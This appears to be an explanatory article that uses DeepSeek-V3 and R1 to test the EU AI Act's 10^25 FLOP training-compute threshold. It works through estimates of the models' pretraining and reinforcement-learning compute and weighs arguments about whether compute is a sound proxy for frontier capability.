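# DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a test of defining frontier AI by training compute

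## DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the 10^25 line

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are large language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Both scored close to the best American models of the time on many published tests, and by DeepSeek's own figures they took far less computation to train. That made them a difficult case for the European Union's AI Act, which uses training computation to identify the most advanced models. The Act sets its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and V3 seems to have needed about a third of that. Whether this is evidence against the threshold, or against any threshold based on training computation, depends on several facts and on a judgement about what the rule is for.

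### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and the AI Act counts this total. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for decimals. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed, and writers on regulation regularly confuse the two.

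A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the network processes trillions of tokens, and after each batch a program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of the next token. Post-training follows and is usually much shorter. Developers fine-tune the network on chosen examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the network produces its own answers and a scoring rule or a second model rewards the good ones. Pretraining took about 96 per cent of the processor time that DeepSeek reported for V3.

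More parameters and more tokens both mean more FLOP, but a design called mixture of experts lets a network grow without a proportional increase in training compute. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses. A router chooses eight of the 256 for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any given token. Because compute depends on the active parameters, training V3 took roughly as much compute per token as training an ordinary network of 37 billion parameters, though V3 has eighteen times as many in which to store what it learns.

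### The company and its releases

When the weights (the learned parameters) of DeepSeek-V3's base model appeared online without an announcement, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-Base* that DeepSeek is an arm of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. The company was then about a year old, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open-source language model to date*. DeepSeek officially launched V3 on 26 December 2024 and reported in *Introducing DeepSeek-V3* (2024) that the pretraining text contained 14.8 trillion tokens.

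The name V3 can mean V3-Base, the pretrained network, or V3 proper, the chat model that DeepSeek made from V3-Base by post-training. DeepSeek also built R1 from V3-Base, rather than from the chat model, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025).

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek's researchers began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning alone. They started from V3-Base, set it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format without prescribing how to reach them. During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.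 For R1, the researchers added fine-tuning on more readable examples before and after a round of reinforcement learning, and then a second round of reinforcement learning aimed partly at helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek first offered a preview called R1-lite on the web, according to *Reasoning Revealed*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. It released the full model on 20 January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 Release* (DeepSeek, 2025) claimed that the model performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and announced that the weights were available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

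DeepSeek released V3 before R1, but V3's post-training used reasoning examples generated by an internal R1 model, so some version of R1 existed before V3 shipped. DeepSeek in turn trained R1 partly on non-reasoning data from V3's fine-tuning set. Anyone adding up the compute behind either model has to decide whether and how to count the compute used to produce this shared data.

The dispute about the AI Act began with the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek later released V3-0324 in March 2025, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December and a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, according to its release list.

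### The 10^25 presumption

The AI Act places basic duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It sets stricter rules for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the rules, these providers must also test their models adversarially, assess and reduce risks at the scale of the whole EU, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft.

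Training compute is the easiest basis for placing a model in the class. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 amendments left this threshold in place, as shown by the text consolidated on 27 July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below it as part of the class by its own decision.

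Lawmakers explained the choice in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the Act's preamble. *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. The law therefore targets capability, but nobody can measure that directly, and lawmakers conceded in the same recital that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only once it is on the market. Compute tends to rise with capability, and they called it "one of the relevant approximations".

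Training compute can also be known early. A developer must reserve processors for a large training run well in advance, so it can tell before the run ends whether the model will cross the line. Lawmakers relied on this in *Recital 112* (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), under which a provider must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the threshold. They were thinking particularly of open models, because precautions are harder to impose once anyone can download the weights. Benchmark scores arrive too late to provide this early warning, which would have been useful for DeepSeek's models because their weights are downloadable.

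*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists as an advantage of compute thresholds that compute tracks the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers and applies to the best-funded ones. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training a model at the 10^25 level at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were building systemic-risk models. DeepSeek's headline cost for V3, $5.576 million, was startlingly low by comparison, although it covers only the final training run at an assumed GPU rental price.

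None of these official texts presents the line as exact. Recital 111 calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve and for supplementing it with benchmarks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe training compute as the most suitable approach for now but an imperfect proxy, according to *EU AI Act Obligations on General-Purpose AI Model Providers*, a note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

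### The argument from DeepSeek

In *DeepSeek fa sballare l'AI Act*, a post to an Italian mailing list on 14 February 2025, Giuseppe Attardi wrote that V3 had dealt the Act a heavy blow by coming in under its fixed compute threshold. That spring, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told a legal news service that DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities "can also be reached with less compute", as reported in Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. He saw this as a reason to adjust the threshold and add other indicators, which the Act already provides for.

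In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), Dinah van der Geest of the human-rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that R1 undermines the idea that a compute threshold can reliably indicate a system's potential impact. She also argues that harm depends on where and how people use a system, and cites a simple risk-profiling algorithm with which the Dutch tax agency wrongly accused families of benefits fraud. That may well be right, but it is an objection to regulating by capability at all, and it would hold even if DeepSeek had used ten times the compute. The DeepSeek models bear on a narrower objection, that training compute is a poor way to identify capable models.

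Laid out in steps, the narrower complaint runs:

1. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 with less than 10^25 FLOP.
2. V3 and R1 matched models that other developers had trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
3. A definition of frontier AI should catch models of that capability.
4. Therefore a fixed compute line misses frontier models.

DeepSeek's published parameter and token counts imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining. Premise 1 depends on whether those counts are accurate and on what else belongs in the total. DeepSeek says its cost figures leave out earlier research and experiments, while Recital 111 counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as part of training. R1's total has to be calculated separately, by adding the compute used in its further training to everything that went into V3-Base. Small errors would not change the result for V3, which would cross the line only if DeepSeek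 had left out roughly 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP that the law counts, about twice the estimate for pretraining.

For premise 2, the easiest comparison is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the line and about eleven times V3's figure. The ratio is the same in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared Llama's 30.8 million GPU-hours with V3's 2.8 million and thought V3 looked like the stronger model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3-Base beat Llama on most benchmarks.

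If those results hold up, premise 2 is true as worded, but that would not establish much. Llama 3.1 may simply have been an inefficient use of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, in which case matching it is weak evidence about the frontier, and the Act's test is a match with the most advanced models. Comparisons with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 therefore matter more, but they are harder to make because OpenAI and Anthropic have not published these models' training compute and outsiders have to estimate it. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3 trailed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on factual questions in English and came slightly below Claude on software engineering tasks. Whether a model counts as a match depends on which tests are used, who runs them, and how many such gaps are allowed. It also matters when the comparison model was released. Equalling last year's best model with less compute is ordinary algorithmic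 progress, which lawmakers expected, but equalling the current best would be a more serious problem for the line.

Premise 3 concerns the purpose of a definition of the frontier, so no measurement can settle it. The Act's recitals support it fairly strongly, since they treat capability as the target and compute as a proxy for it. Someone who values the line mainly because it keeps burdens off cheaper projects might accept that it misses a few capable models. It also matters whether "definition" means the number alone or the whole rule, including designation. In CSIS's *DeepSeek*, a think-tank analysis from early 2025, Laura Caroli put R1 well below 10^25 FLOP but thought the AI Office could still designate it as a systemic-risk model.

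Because V3 and R1 share one pretrained base, they are closer to one example than two. Lawmakers called compute an approximation and never claimed that every frontier model lies above 10^25 FLOP. One exception would refute that claim, but an approximation can still be useful despite an exception. A critic who wants to discard the line therefore needs evidence that such exceptions are common or becoming so. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article on these thresholds, makes this kind of case when it argues that gains in training efficiency will keep eroding them.

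The 10^25 FLOP threshold misses V3, but that does not show whether it should be raised or lowered. Regnier said in the same statement that large numbers of models were probably already above 10^25. Lowering the threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to include V3 would also bring in many models that nobody regards as frontier.

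## Estimating the training compute of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek described V3's training in tokens and GPU-hours, so anyone who wants a FLOP total has to calculate it. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two methods. A provider can count the operations the network performs on each token, or multiply the time its chips ran by their speed. The Commission accepts either method, or any other, as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent.

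With the right inputs, both methods give about 3.3 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, depending on how much of the minor work they include. But it is easy to use the wrong number of parameters in the operation count or the wrong peak chip speed in the hardware calculation.

### Counting operations

During training the network makes one pass after another over batches of text, and the Commission's general formula multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each. For dense language models, in which every token uses every parameter, there is a shortcut:

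C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network, takes 4 FLOP because it involves two calculations of that size. One finds how the prediction error depends on the numbers entering each layer, so that the correction can be passed back to the previous layer. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves. DeepSeek names all three calculations in its account of V3's training system.

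With V3's active parameters and token count, the formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models and their training compute, did the same calculation in January 2025 and rounded the result to 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Experts that the router skips do not count toward V3's training compute, because the general formula includes only operations that the network performs. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, likewise counts only the active experts. The annex's shortcut defines P as the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models, and V3 is a mixture of experts. Mistakenly putting in all 671 billion parameters gives 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP, almost six times the threshold, which makes V3 appear to be a systemic-risk model by a wide margin.

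DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours also rule out the larger figure. Performing 5.96 × 10^25 FLOP in that time would have required each chip to average about 6.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly three times its theoretical maximum.

Outsiders can check the figure of 37 billion parameters per token against V3's published configuration file. As Epoch AI worked out, the file describes 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and each expert has three 2,048 by 7,168 matrices. That makes about 654 billion parameters in the routed experts. Each token uses about 20 billion of these, in the experts the router picks for it, plus about 17 billion parameters outside the routed experts. The token count is harder to check because the downloadable weights don't record how much text the model was trained on, so the estimate relies on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion.

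### What the rule of thumb leaves out

The largest omission from 6 × P × D is part of attention, the step in which the network compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage. This part multiplies numbers derived from one token by numbers derived from another, so it involves no parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the total compute for training V3 at about 250 billion FLOP per token for passages of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion by the rule of thumb. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the higher figure comes to 3.70 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13 per cent more than the rule of thumb gives.

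For most large models the difference is much smaller. The same engineers give 2,448 billion FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B, which is within 1 per cent of the rule of thumb. V3 departs further from the rule because its design reduces computation in the experts but not in attention, so attention makes up a larger share of the total.

The estimate also depends on whether attention compute includes comparisons with later tokens. Tokens attend only to earlier ones, so nearly half of the comparisons in a passage are unnecessary, and the 250 billion figure excludes them. Some software includes them, which brings the total for V3's pretraining to about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

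Multi-token prediction adds a little more compute. DeepSeek trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one, using an extra module with one additional layer and a second pass through the network's output stage. DeepSeek's published dimensions imply about 10 billion extra FLOP per token, or 1.5 × 10^23 in all. If Zhao and colleagues already included the module in their 250 billion, counting it again makes the total slightly too high.

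After pretraining, DeepSeek extended V3's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, from about 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then to 128,000. Each stage used 1,000 batches of about 63 million tokens. Together they used less than 1 per cent as many tokens as pretraining but 4.5 per cent as many GPU-hours, because attention requires more computation per token on longer passages. Counting the operations gives roughly 1 × 10^23 FLOP for the two stages. Multiplying the GPU-hours by the chips' average speed in pretraining gives about 1.7 × 10^23, which is probably too high if the chips ran less efficiently on long passages.

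| Part of V3's training | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, by 6 × P × D | 3.29 × 10^24 |
| Attention between tokens in pretraining | 0.41 × 10^24 |
| Multi-token prediction | about 0.15 × 10^24 |
| Context extension | 0.10 to 0.17 × 10^24 |
| Post-training | under 0.01 × 10^24 |
| Total | about 4.0 × 10^24 |

The fuller total is about 22 per cent above the rule-of-thumb figure, so a provider that reported 3.29 × 10^24 would still be within the Commission's 30 per cent tolerance. Including the whole attention grid raises the total to about 4.5 × 10^24, which would put the reported figure outside the tolerance, but both totals are well below the threshold.

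These rows exclude recomputation. To save memory, DeepSeek's training software discarded certain intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass. The Commission lets providers leave out this extra arithmetic. The total also excludes the compute used for synthetic data and earlier experiments, which raise harder legal questions.

### Working from GPU-hours

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the network's design. The Commission's formula is:

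C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak used for the model's own calculations. DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours for each stage on its cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which gives N and L.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | 54.2 |
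| Context extension | 119,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | 56.7 |

Pretraining therefore took 2.664 million × 3,600, or 9.59 × 10^9, GPU-seconds.

Estimates differ in the peak speed they assume. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 chip, to comply with export rules. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has slower links to neighbouring chips and less capacity for 64-bit arithmetic, which language-model training hardly uses. The H100's peak speeds should therefore apply for the number formats used in training. In one of its worked examples, the Commission uses 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second for the H100, which is the peak for 16-bit numbers.

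DeepSeek ran most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit number format that in theory doubles the speed to about 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Epoch AI used a third figure, 1.513 × 10^15, which is the 8-bit peak of a slower version of the chip on a plug-in PCIe card. This appears to be the wrong version. Zhao and colleagues describe their chips as the SXM version, which mounts directly on the server's board. The V3 report is consistent with this, since it describes servers with eight GPUs joined through Nvidia's NVSwitch.

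The second column of the table below gives the utilisation implied by each peak and the 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP from the operation count. The last two columns give the pretraining compute implied by each peak and an assumed utilisation.

| Assumed peak (FLOP per second) | Implied utilisation | Compute at 40% | Compute at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.989 × 10^15 (16-bit, SXM) | 35% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
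| 1.513 × 10^15 (8-bit, PCIe) | 23% | 5.8 × 10^24 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.979 × 10^15 (8-bit, SXM) | 17% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |

All three implied utilisations correspond to the same speed, about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. They differ because the same speed is a smaller fraction of a higher peak. Epoch AI's choice of card therefore did not affect its compute estimate, because Epoch AI calculated the total from the operation count and then derived the 23 per cent utilisation from it.

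The choice between the 16-bit and 8-bit peak matters a great deal when an estimator has to guess utilisation. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical range for large training runs. With the 16-bit peak, that range yields 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pretraining, which includes the figure calculated from parameters and tokens. With the 8-bit peak, it yields 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24. An estimate on *artemium's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, assumes an 8-bit peak of 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second, 2.8 million GPU-hours and 40 per cent utilisation. This gives 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, 70 per cent above the figure from parameters and tokens.

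A regulator could make a larger error by following the annex's own example, in which the Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation to illustrate the hardware method. Applying that rate to the 8-bit SXM peak and all 2.788 million GPU-hours gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1 per cent below the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. DeepSeek's use of eight-bit (FP8) training therefore reduced the GPU-hours and cost of training V3 but did not reduce its FLOP total.

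### Measured utilisation

DeepSeek's engineers have since published V3's measured training speed, so it no longer has to be guessed. Zhao and colleagues recorded it on 2,048 GPUs while comparing two network layouts for their cluster. Each GPU averaged 385 × 10^12 FLOP per second, or 38.94 per cent of the 16-bit peak. Counting the whole attention grid raises these figures to 432 × 10^12 and 43.73 per cent. The 35 per cent in the table is lower only because the rule of thumb omits attention.

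Multiplying 385 × 10^12 by the 9.59 × 10^9 GPU-seconds gives 3.69 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the figure from 250 billion FLOP per token. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the hardware method also depends on a count of operations. Chips don't measure useful operations directly, so engineers calculate utilisation by counting the operations that the design requires and dividing by the time taken. Multiplying by the time again gives back the original count. This is also a reason to prefer counting operations, as Epoch AI's guide does, whenever a developer has published enough detail.

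The measurement does provide a check on training time. DeepSeek's 2024 report gives a batch of 15,360 passages of about 4,096 tokens for most of pretraining, or 62.9 million tokens per step. The engineers' 2025 paper gives 19.926 seconds per step. Together these figures imply 272.8 billion tokens a day, which matches the throughput listed in the 2025 paper. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.2 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.664 million DeepSeek had reported. This agreement shows that the figures are consistent, but it cannot prove that the run happened as described, because both documents come from DeepSeek.

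A utilisation of 39 per cent is also ordinary. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists 41 to 42 per cent of the same 16-bit peak for Nemotron-4 340B, a dense model that Nvidia trained on H100s. V3 might have been expected to have lower utilisation, because a mixture of experts spreads its experts over many chips and has to send each token's data to the chips that hold the chosen experts. DeepSeek estimated that this communication would take about as long as the calculation, and it wrote software to do both at once. The communication still occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, and chips were idle for about 2 of the 20 seconds in each step while they waited for work from other stages.

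The comparison slightly overstates V3's efficiency. Most of its arithmetic ran in an 8-bit format with twice the peak speed of 16-bit, so 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak is only about 19 per cent of the 8-bit peak. No single peak is quite right for the whole run, since DeepSeek kept attention and several other sensitive operations at higher precision.

### Outside estimates

William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, applied a general formula for language models to the number and width of V3's layers. He estimated that training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours (Press, 2025, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*). He called the agreement with DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million hours remarkably good and concluded that V3 follows the known relations between a model's size and the compute needed to train it.

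The agreement is partly luck, because two of Press's choices largely cancel. He counts a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, which halves his answer, whereas the Commission, in its factor of 6, and chip makers, in their speed figures, count them as two. He also assumes that most of the training used passages of 32,000 tokens, but DeepSeek reports a maximum of about 4,000 in pretraining, so he overestimates the computation for attention. With both corrected, his formula gives about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is closer to the DeepSeek engineers' figure than his published result is.

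Press's GPU-hour figure also assumes that each chip delivers 300 × 10^12 of his combined operations per second. Counted the same way, the chips' measured speed was under 200 × 10^12. The corrected formula is still a useful check on the arithmetic, because it gives the same total without using the 37 billion active parameters. It doesn't check the figure of 14.8 trillion tokens, which Press took from DeepSeek.

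Epoch AI also keeps a list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. V3 is not among the 33 publicly disclosed models in the version from about mid-2025, which is consistent with Epoch AI's January estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

When a developer publishes too little to support either of the Commission's methods, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. It tests this approach by hiding a model's known compute and predicting it from the model's scores. The predictions are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, but the error was much larger for V3's predecessor, DeepSeek-V2. The benchmark method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI puts the true figure at 1.0 × 10^24. An error of the same size for V3 would give 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so if DeepSeek had kept its parameter and token counts secret, an outsider judging by performance could easily have concluded that V3 exceeded the threshold.

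### The margin below 10^25

At the utilisation implied by the rule of thumb, DeepSeek would have needed about 8.1 million GPU-hours to reach 10^25 FLOP, or 165 days on its 2,048 GPUs instead of 54. It could have reached that total by training the same network on 45 trillion tokens, or a network with 113 billion active parameters on the same text.

The fuller total of 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP is closer to the 10^25 threshold, but DeepSeek would still have needed two and a half times as much compute to reach it. Even if the true total were 30 per cent higher, it would be only about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

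The reported GPU-hours also limit how much compute the run could have used, even if the parameter and token counts are wrong. For the run to reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.664 million GPU-hours, each chip would have had to average 1.04 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That exceeds the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic it would require 53 per cent utilisation for the entire run, about three times the 17 per cent implied by the operation count and above the usual range even for 16-bit training. The reported run could therefore have exceeded 10^25 FLOP only if DeepSeek had also understated its GPU-hours.

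## Adding the compute of R1 and the later versions

R1 was built on V3-Base, so its total includes the 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP of V3's pretraining, or about 4.0 × 10^24 by the fuller count. R1's own training added 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of the time DeepSeek reported for V3. For the rest of 2025, DeepSeek extended and retrained models of the same design without getting near 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro, a larger model with a new design that followed in April 2026, is close enough to 10^25 that it falls above or below depending on how the compute is counted.

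### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek went through two rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after R1-Zero, and both rounds started from V3-Base:

1. Reinforcement learning on V3-Base produced R1-Zero.
2. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions. The researchers kept correct, readable answers, had V3 and human annotators tidy them up, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
3. They applied reinforcement learning to this fine-tuned model, with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
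4. The model from step 3 wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning questions, and the researchers kept about 600,000 correct ones. With some 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, this made a set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens.
5. They returned to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on that set for two or three passes.
6. A final 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning produced R1. Rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness applied only in the last 400.

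Because of the restart in step 5, R1's weights are not derived from R1-Zero's. R1-Zero contributed only text to R1, some of it indirectly, but accounted for more than two thirds of the reported GPU-hours. The totals here include all compute spent on generating data, whether or not the law counts it.

Fine-tuning took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Its three passes over 804,745 samples covered about 13 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining text. Nearly all the rest of the compute R1 added went into reinforcement learning.

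### Where reinforcement learning uses compute

DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model wrote 16 separate answers to each of 32 questions. A program scored every answer, and the software then compared each score with the others for the same question:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Here r is the answer's reward and A determines how strongly the update makes that answer more or less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. Then A is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, although generating the answers takes just as much compute.

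Each answer requires compute at several steps. The model first generates it one token at a time, with a forward pass for each token. A reference copy of the model then processes the finished answer, so that the update can penalise the model for drifting too far from the copy. Finally, the model being trained processes the answer again, with a forward and a backward pass, to adjust its parameters. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, usually also trains a second network of similar size to predict rewards. DeepSeek avoided that extra compute by using the group average instead.

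The compute therefore depends on how much text the model writes:

C = steps × questions per step × answers per question × tokens per answer × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Epoch AI set the last factor at 8. The backward pass accounts for 4, as in pretraining. Generating text would normally account for 2, but V3 saves memory by compressing its record of earlier tokens, which requires more arithmetic. At around 4,000 tokens, attention takes about as much compute as the parameters do, which doubles the 2 to 4. The total of 8 leaves out the reference copy's pass and the repeated forward pass in training, so 12 is probably closer for DeepSeek's setup.

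### Epoch AI's estimate and DeepSeek's figures

When R1 came out in January 2025, DeepSeek had not published the number of questions per training step or the number of answers per question. Epoch AI assumed 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and read the number of steps and the average answer length off the charts in the R1 paper. It estimated 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP for R1-Zero, nearly a fifth of the compute used to pretrain V3. Epoch AI called the batch size its largest source of uncertainty and thought the true figure might be half as large.

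DeepSeek published the actual settings in a revised version of the paper, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

| | Epoch AI's assumptions | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Tokens at 4,000 per answer | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP, with a factor of 8 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^21 |

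With Epoch AI's formula and answer length, the published settings give about a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate. The table shows 6.2 rather than Epoch AI's 6.1 because of rounding.

An average of 4,000 tokens is probably too low for the whole run, because DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 and answers became much longer. An average of 10,000 tokens and a factor of 12 would give 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A range of 1 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP seems reasonable for R1-Zero. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, the total would have been 211 billion tokens, a tenth of what Epoch AI assumed.

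The revised paper's figures for the amount of data are not entirely consistent. The paper counts the 10,400 steps as 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 questions, but it lists fewer than 90,000 reasoning problems. If the list is complete and 1.6 is right, R1-Zero generated less than half as many answers as the table shows, which would lower the estimate further.

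DeepSeek also reported the processor time:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (512 GPUs for about 198 hours) | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 (512 GPUs for about 80 hours) | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

These GPU-hours are enough to reject Epoch AI's January estimate of 6.1 × 10^23 operations without counting tokens. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours are 3.64 × 10^8 GPU-seconds. At the peak speed Epoch AI assumed, 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10^23 operations. The faster SXM chips that DeepSeek's engineers describe could have performed up to 7.2 × 10^23, but reaching the estimate would have taken 85 per cent utilisation. V3's pretraining reached about 19 per cent of the same peak, so the estimate is implausible on those chips, though not strictly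 impossible.

Epoch AI's cost estimate was more accurate than its compute estimate. It put the GPU time for all of R1's additional training at around $1 million, a little over three times the reported $294,000, whereas its FLOP figure for R1-Zero was too high by a factor of perhaps 20 to 60. The FLOP error was larger because Epoch AI assumed that the chips would reach about the same share of their peak speed as in pretraining, but they reached far less. If R1-Zero took 1 to 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the chips averaged 3 to 8 per cent of their 16-bit peak, compared with 39 per cent in V3's pretraining.

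Such low utilisation is plausible for this kind of training, because many chips are underused for much of the time while the longest answers finish. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 steps, so the run had 650 rounds, which took about 18 minutes each on average. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's public service generated about 50 tokens per second for each request. At that speed, an answer of 32,768 tokens takes about 11 minutes and one of 65,536 takes about 22. If at least one answer in every round reached the length limit, generation alone would have taken about 143 of the 198 hours.

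### An upper bound for R1

R1 is below the threshold whichever of these guesses about answer length is right. Even if all 147,000 GPU-hours ran at the full 8-bit peak of the faster chip, which no real training run achieves, they would provide 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding this to V3's compute gives 4.3 × 10^24 with the rule-of-thumb figure and about 5 × 10^24 with the fuller one, so R1's total is at most half the threshold.

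At the speed measured in V3's pretraining, the same hours would amount to only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Judging by R1-Zero's token count, the real addition was probably smaller still, about 1 per cent of V3's total or less. Epoch AI's mistake would not have changed the legal result. Even with its R1-Zero figure doubled to allow for the later rounds, as it suggested for a conservative estimate, the total including V3 is about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

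The 147,000 hours exclude preliminary tests that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips with a 30-billion-parameter model. Like the hours for V3, this figure depends on DeepSeek's own reporting.

### The versions released in 2025

DeepSeek's V3.1, V3.2 and May update of R1 all kept the original V3 design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. If each model also builds on its predecessor's weights, the compute adds up across versions, and the total for a line of models might cross 10^25 FLOP even though no single run comes close.

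The best documented addition is in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on its December model. DeepSeek trained the base network of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1, on another 943.7 billion tokens to adapt it to sparse attention. A small auxiliary network, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens, and the main network attends only to the 2,048 that score highest. Warming up the indexer took a negligible 2.1 billion further tokens. By the rule of thumb, the extra pretraining comes to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and attention and the indexer might bring it to 3 × 10^23.

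Post-training had also grown. It cost 0.2 per cent as much as pretraining for the original V3 and 5.5 per cent as much for R1, and DeepSeek put its budget for V3.2 at more than 10 per cent. Part of the V3.2 budget went on specialist models. DeepSeek trained these separately with reinforcement learning in fields such as mathematics, programming and search, then used them to write training data for the final model.

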